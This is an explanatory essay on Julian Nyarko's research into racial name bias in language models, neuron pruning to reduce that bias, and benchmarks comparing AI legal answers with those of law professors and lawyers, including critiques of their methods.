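Researchers have long sent employers identical résumés under different names to see who gets a call back. The 2024 name audit applied this method to language models. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko wrote 42 prompts about purchases, hiring, chess matches, elections or athletes' rankings. They inserted 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white men or women, and ran every combination 100 times, for 168,000 responses. They mainly tested GPT-4, but also GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama-3 70B, Mistral Large and PaLM-2.

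These are GPT-4's average suggestions for a buyer's first offer, by the race associated with the seller's name:

| Item | Information in the prompt | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | None | $74 | $154 |
| Bicycle | Model and year | $338 | $342 |
| Bicycle | Also a $500 list value | $394 | $394 |
| Car | None | $16,410 | $18,718 |
| Car | Model and year | $8,175 | $8,199 |
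| Car | Also a $15,000 list value | $12,315 | $12,461 |
| House | None | $351,640 | $348,488 |
| House | Size and location | $275,710 | $302,528 |
| House | Also a $500,000 list value | $449,412 | $449,675 |

The largest gap was for bicycles, where white men's names drew an average offer of $226 and Black women's $61. Giving the model a list value nearly eliminated the gaps, but giving it only a description could create one. When GPT-4 was given details of a house, its answers sometimes included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Across the other scenarios, Black women's names generally got the worst results. The one consistent exception was basketball, where Black athletes ranked higher.

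The prompts told the model to give its best guess as a number only, which probably brought out stereotypes that a longer conversation might weaken. Names can signal income or class as well as race. Because Salinas and colleagues had measured the effect of a name and not of race itself, they classed their results as possible evidence of disparate impact. On the podcast, Nyarko called the same study an example of disparate treatment. Salinas and colleagues' label is more careful, although they note that some legal scholars would disagree with it.

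All of these models are old, and newer audits have found more mixed results. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, collected 300,000 responses from six models that run on a user's own hardware. The models still favoured white names when choosing between two names to fill a blank, but race had a smaller effect than gender, age or a name's popularity. The results also depended heavily on the sentence containing the blank.

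*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews two other studies that make name audits harder to interpret. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that signaling the same group in a different way could change the size and even the direction of the measured bias. Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and whether the model rated or ranked applicants mattered about as much as the name did. The gaps measured in 2024 therefore don't reliably predict how a current model will behave, and a company would have to test its own model on its own task.

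### Removing bias from inside a model

Nyarko next asked where in the model the bias is located. If the same few neurons (small computing units in the network) caused it in every context, a developer could disable them once for all users. *Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025), which Nyarko co-authored, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model.

They gave the model prompts with Black and white names and scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by its output weights and adding up the results over the prompt. They then pruned the neurons that ranked in the top 40% for Black names but outside the top 35% for white names, which means they set those neurons' activity to zero. Because the cutoffs differ, this method also prunes some neurons that respond equally to both groups of names, such as one that ranks at 37% for both.

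Bias here is the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (mean for Black names − mean for white names) / pooled standard deviation

Zero means no average gap, and a negative number means lower offers to Black sellers. The researchers measured the gap on purchase prompts for ten products, chosen from thirty because they showed the largest gaps. To test whether a fix also works on other prompts, they selected the neurons to prune in three ways: using the same prompt, the other nine purchase prompts, or prompts about services, activities and personal finance. They also tried pruning attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each word draws on earlier ones.

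| Source of the pruned parts | SMD, neurons | SMD, attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Other purchase prompts | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Other kinds of question | −0.37 | −0.57 |

After pruning, at least 98% of the answers stayed within the normal price range, so the model still worked for this task. The researchers didn't test whether it wrote or reasoned as well as before.

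On the podcast, Nyarko said that roughly half of the bias was the same in every context and the other half depended heavily on context. The paper's figure is lower. Pruning neurons selected from other kinds of question removed about 40% of the bias (from −0.59 to −0.37). The figure also depends on the technique, since the same calculation for attention heads gives about 3%. The neurons for the last test had to appear in the results for all nine of the other prompts, which left fewer to prune, so some of the weaker effect may come from pruning less. The experiment supports the claim that bias in this model was partly general and partly specific to the task, but it can't measure either share precisely.

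### Developers and deployers

Nyarko concludes that if bias depends on the task, regulators have to look at the deployer, the business that puts the model to work, as well as the developer, because a developer can't foresee every use. If a few neurons caused all the bias, he said, regulators could tell companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to make their models safe for every use. Ma and colleagues say that liability for deployers "may be a necessary component" of regulation. They favour the EU AI Act's emphasis on specific high-risk uses, and they doubt that the maker of a general model is as effective a target in employment cases such as *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over résumé-screening software.

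The evidence for this comes from one small model and one way of editing it, and a developer might get broader results by training on examples from many fields. Deployers of a closed model may also be unable to prune it, because the companies that sell access don't expose its neurons. But a deployer can test the model's answers, remove names from prompts or add reliable figures, and the name audit suggests that including a list price can greatly reduce bias. Salinas and colleagues consider such audits cheap enough to be routine before a model's release, and they want more of them at deployment.

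The division also doesn't work when someone asks ChatGPT directly what to offer for a used car, which is the situation the name audit imitated. OpenAI is then both developer and deployer, so a rule aimed at separate deployers wouldn't cover that case. These points are compatible with the modest version of Nyarko's claim, that duties on developers alone aren't enough, but they count against moving most of the responsibility to deployers, especially since even the general fix removed a substantial part of the bias.

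Nyarko also wrote a *Boston Globe* article with Goel and Roseanna Sommers on why predictions may be unfair whether a person or an algorithm makes them. His CV lists him among the many co-authors of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report on large general-purpose models. He said on the podcast that only part of liftlab's work is aimed at regulation, and that with so many similar audits now available, he finds it hard to tell which ones have changed what AI companies do.

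## Testing how well language models do legal work

Nyarko's first large test of legal AI used questions with one right answer. Much legal work has no single right answer, so in later tests he had professors and practising lawyers pick the better of two answers. This is closer to how lawyers judge each other's work, but it is harder to tell why they preferred an answer.

### LegalBench

In *LegalBench* (2023), Guha, Nyarko and colleagues built a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method for comparing AI models. They wanted lawyers to decide what it measured, so in August 2022 they published a call for tasks that were either useful in practice or interesting as legal reasoning. Contributors adapted existing datasets, supplied data that scholars had coded by hand for earlier research, and wrote new exercises. The finished benchmark had 162 tasks from 36 sources, and the paper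 had 40 authors, including Daniel Ho, Sharad Goel and Megan Ma.

American law students learn to analyse a problem in four steps: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. LegalBench tests each step separately. It also tests whether a model can interpret legal texts and recognise what a passage of legal argument does. In one task, Alice sells Bob her bike for $50, and the model must classify the contract as governed by either the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which covers sales of goods, or the common law. The answer is the UCC, because a bike is a movable good.

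A program can score most of the tasks by checking the model's answer against the correct one. For the tasks that ask for an explanation, a person with legal training graded whether the explanation contained errors and whether it contained any reasoning. An explanation that named the Uniform Commercial Code and restated the rule, but never mentioned that a bike is a good, was graded as free of errors but lacking reasoning.

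GPT-4 did best of the 20 models tested in 2023, averaging 89.9 out of 100 on reaching conclusions but only 59.2 on recalling rules. These scores are out of date because all 20 models are now several generations old.

LegalBench's limits matter more today. Nearly three-quarters of its tasks involve interpreting a text, often a single contract clause, and none involves a long document. Guha and colleagues included only questions with objectively correct answers and warned that the benchmark doesn't help where "reasonable minds may differ". It can still show whether a model recognises an audit clause, but not whether the model can write a good merger memo. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places LegalBench among the early legal benchmarks and describes a shift towards having experts assess open-ended work.

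Tests with fixed answers do suit some government work. In Nyarko and Ho's 2025 project for the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, officials can in principle check whether the model sent a citizen's tip to the right place. That is much easier than deciding whether a contract is good.

### Law professors compare AI with their peers

In autumn 2024, Nyarko gave his contracts students an AI tutor. In *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a 2026 Stanford Law School podcast interview, he recalled that his team had to monitor every conversation and correct the tutor's fairly common mistakes. Before offering a tutor again, he wanted to know whether newer models still needed that much supervision.

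Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, tested this with 16 contracts professors from 14 American law schools, who all taught from the same casebook:

1. Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class, with short model answers. The researchers chose 40 questions, ten each on cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical facts and policy.
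2. Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible.
3. Two Google systems answered the same questions. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other was NotebookLM, which runs largely on the same model but could also draw on the casebook.
4. The professors saw pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could flag either answer as harmful to learning.

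In one hypothetical, a sponsor offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz. When the swimmers are halfway there, the sponsor shouts "I revoke!" through a bullhorn, and the student asks whether the winner can still claim the prize.

The professors made 2,918 comparisons, a few of them between two AI answers. When they compared an AI answer with a professor's, they preferred the AI answer 75.33% of the time on average.

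| Author of the answer | Win rate against the other side | Harmful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.92% | 3.41% |
| NotebookLM | 74.75% | 3.64% |
| Professors | 24.67% | 12.06% |

The two systems together had a harmful-answer rate of 3.53%. Individual professors' rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%, and their win rates against the AI ranged from 3% to 51%. All 16 professors preferred the AI answers on average, and the most sceptical chose them 56% of the time. Nyarko had expected the models to finish in the top third.

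The participants are almost certainly co-authors of the paper, since it lists 16 co-authors from outside Stanford, at 14 law schools. This is unlikely to have helped the AI, because they voted without knowing who had written what. A bigger concern is that only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and professors from top-ranked schools were overrepresented.

### Was it a test of judgment?

Salinas and colleagues present the result as evidence that models can meet a professional standard even where there is no single right answer. Professors preferred the AI's answers at similar rates on all four kinds of question. *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, a commentary on the study, suggests that knowing the rule and "thinking like a lawyer" may be less distinct than professors think, or that models have become good at imitating legal thinking.

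But the professors who wrote the 40 questions said that 24 of them had a clear answer, including eight of the ten hypotheticals. They said the same of only one of the ten policy questions, so those are a better test of judgment. The AI did about as well on them as on the rest.

The paper also argues that the professors shared a standard and weren't just following personal taste. It compares how often two professors agreed about the same pair with the lowest agreement arithmetically possible given the AI's win rate. This test is too lenient, because two professors who each picked the AI 76% of the time without considering the particular answers would still agree in about 64% of cases (0.76² + 0.24²). Actual agreement was about 65% for hypotheticals and doctrine, 68% for cases and statutes, and 77% for policy. By this rough check, there is good evidence of a shared standard on policy questions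 but little on hypotheticals and doctrine.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A simple win rate can mislead when contestants face different opponents. The researchers therefore also used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each contestant *i* a strength aᵢ and estimates the strengths from all the results together:

P(i beats j) = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(aᵢ) + exp(aⱼ))

If an AI has a strength of 1.50, Professor B 0.41 and Professor C 0, the exponentials of those strengths are about 4.5, 1.5 and 1.

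- The AI beats B with probability 4.5 / (4.5 + 1.5) = 75%.
- B beats C with probability 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60%.
- The AI beats C with probability 4.5 / (4.5 + 1) = 82%.

The first two results are enough to predict the third, even if nobody compared the AI with C. The model rates everyone on one scale of strength, so it can't represent a case where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

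In this ranking, Gemini came first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third. Oddly, access to the casebook didn't help NotebookLM. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training already covered first-year contract law, or that long chapters made it harder for NotebookLM to find the relevant passage.

The professors didn't have time to judge more models, so the researchers used another language model, Llama-4 Maverick, as a judge. They first checked it against the professors' votes, and it matched the majority about as often as the most typical professor did. It then made 42,652 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first and ChatGPT 5.4 second, and every AI system ranked above the professors' average.

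Nyarko said in the Stanford Law School interview that the gap between AI and professors grows "quite consistently" as models improve. In the paper's ranking, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro is below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI judges also tend to rate long answers higher, so the exact order is less reliable than the finding that newer models still beat the professors.

### How much did length matter?

Stanford Law School's press release, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, says that the researchers calibrated the AI answers to match the length and structure of human ones. In interviews, Nyarko puts more emphasis on how the answers still differed. He found the AI answers more complete, with edge cases and exceptions that professors often left out, and he says that features such as length explain part of the AI's advantage.

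The prompts limited the length of the models' answers but didn't make the two answers in a pair equally long. The researchers told the models to aim for 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and to write at most 155. They took this range from the sample answers that professors had submitted with their questions. The professors wrote the answers used in the contest later, under the three-minute guideline.

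Length was the only one of the seven measured writing features associated with winning. An answer one standard deviation longer than its competitor had about 1.9 times the odds of being chosen. Readable prose and teaching devices, such as asking the student a question, were associated with losing. The AI won more often than the researchers predicted from these seven features alone, most likely because its answers had better content, although seven features can't capture everything about style.

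### Objections to the tutoring study

The study tested single exchanges of one question and one answer, while real office hours are a conversation. Nyarko told Stanford Engineering that some professors wrote their answers as a dialogue that would lead the student to the solution, but their colleagues didn't reward them for it. He accepts this limit and imagines the AI as a teaching assistant who is always available, with professors still doing the longer teaching.

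The professors also had little time. Nyarko replies that he wanted to imitate a student asking a question after class. That is a fair comparison for deciding whether to offer a tutor, but it doesn't show that the model knows more contract law than a professor who has an afternoon to prepare. Removing the few answers from professors who didn't teach the topic or had looked something up barely changed the results, but this check can't show what the professors would have written with more time.

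Most importantly, nobody measured whether students learned anything. Nyarko often cites an experiment in which some students had AI help on a first task and nobody had it on a second. On the second task, the students who had lost their AI help gave up sooner and did worse work. He told Stanford Engineering that he and his colleagues had run a similar study in law and couldn't find these effects, but he gave no figures. He now wants to compare classes with and without AI tutors. For now, he is comfortable with students using AI for short questions but not for homework, where the struggle is part of the learning.

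His Stanford colleague Lisa Ouellette got weaker results from AI in intellectual property law. Salinas and colleagues cite her study, *Can AI Hold Office Hours?* (2025), among several with less favourable findings. They point out that their own study used newer "reasoning" models, compared AI answers with human ones and asked for preferences, while other studies marked answers against a set standard. Nyarko is "cautiously optimistic" that his result extends to other subjects, but Ouellette's result is a reason to test an AI tutor in each subject before relying on it.

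### JudgmentBench

The tutoring study's method is called pairwise comparison. Many companies instead use a rubric, which is a preset list of criteria for awarding points to an answer. To explain the difference, Nyarko says that few people could write a rubric for creativity, but most could say which of two paintings is more creative.

Yang, Nyarko and colleagues tested both methods on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting questions for jurors or revising a clause in a client's favour. They needed to know the quality of the answers in advance, so they told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of depth, precision, judgment and similar qualities. Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, assessed the answers, each alternating between methods from task to task.

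| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the answer meant to be better | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per assessment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that a method put the three levels in the intended order on every task, and 0 means no relationship between its order and the intended one. The 0.908 is for a panel of lawyers, because the researchers combined the votes on each task before ranking the levels. Individual lawyers picked the intended answer only about two-thirds of the time. With roughly 17 votes on each pair of levels, a majority would be right more than 90% of the time if the lawyers judged independently.

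The rubrics did badly partly because, on about three-quarters of the comparisons of individual criteria, the better and worse answers got the same points. Better rubrics might improve the results. Unlike a vote, a rubric can also show why an answer lost.

The comparisons also had a problem, because the answer meant to be better was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. For a follow-up, the researchers kept the excellent answers and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. The excellent answers won only 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

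The revised paper separates the effect of length (L) from everything else (Q), on the assumption that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts:

- Before: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
- After: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The plausible range is wide, from about 44% to 94%. Some of this length effect may be legitimate, because a longer memo can cover more risks, and rewriting an answer to be longer may have improved it.

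With length balanced, the model implies a win rate of 57%, close to the rubrics' 54%. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so they don't show that the methods are equally good. But they weaken Nyarko's interpretation in the Stanford Law School interview, where he inferred from comparisons working "much, much better" that legal quality may be more like an art than a science. The lawyers may have recognised quality that a rubric can't express, or favoured the longer document. The same doubt applies to the tutoring study, although its 155-word limit left less room for differences in length.

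Harvey, one of liftlab's advisers, supplied the tasks and rubrics, and one of its employees is a co-author. The main result does little to promote Harvey, because Harvey's own benchmark uses those rubrics. The researchers have published the data, so others can try different rubrics on the same answers.

### What Nyarko thinks AI can do for law

Nyarko told Stanford Engineering in 2026 that "AI is good at doing law," and he now thinks the more interesting question is how to use it well. He doesn't think the tutoring study shows lawyers are replaceable, because answering short questions about contract law is very different from their daily work. In the press release, he argued against "wholesale adoption" of AI tutors but said "blanket skepticism" may be just as unwarranted.

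Nyarko's main worry is that untrained users trust drafts because they look right. In the Stanford Law School interview, he said that more people now file lawsuits without a lawyer, and he thinks they are often too enthusiastic about what AI gives them. His own team asked a Claude Opus model to draft venture-financing documents from a term sheet, a summary of the deal's main terms. The result looked fine to him, but a colleague who specialises in the field called the company charter "total trash, basically".

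The team then gave the model the National Venture Capital Association's standard documents and more structured instructions. After about a week of adjustments, the model produced a set of five agreements that several experts considered high quality. Nyarko calls this trial anecdotal. It suggests that breaking a complicated job into parts helps, but the standard documents already contained much of the expertise, so the trial can't show how much the model contributed.

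Even an expert drafter often has to guess which risks are worth negotiating over. Merger lawyers bargain hard over when a "material adverse event" lets a buyer back out of the deal, but nobody has good data on how often the wording changes the outcome of a dispute. Liftlab's contract risk tool is meant to help, but it draws on court opinions, which miss the many disputes that settle before a court rules. Nyarko says that contract scholars' "holy grail" would be to follow every contract at a partner organisation and record what happened to it.

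He also argues that judgment doesn't belong only to humans, because some of what lawyers call judgment can become a structured process that a model handles well. He expects people in 2031 to see that they had drawn too sharp a line between human judgment and what models can do. He still expects lawyers to exist and to keep some of the work that requires judgment. He starts his own research projects by discussing the plan for an hour or two with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asks him questions about it. But he warns that it makes decisions in the background that only a trained researcher will catch.

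Above all, Nyarko hopes AI will make legal services much cheaper, so that more people can get good help. But people who can't afford a lawyer are the least likely to notice a bad draft. If his financing trial is a guide, they will need tools that specialists have already structured and checked, and someone will have to pay for that work.
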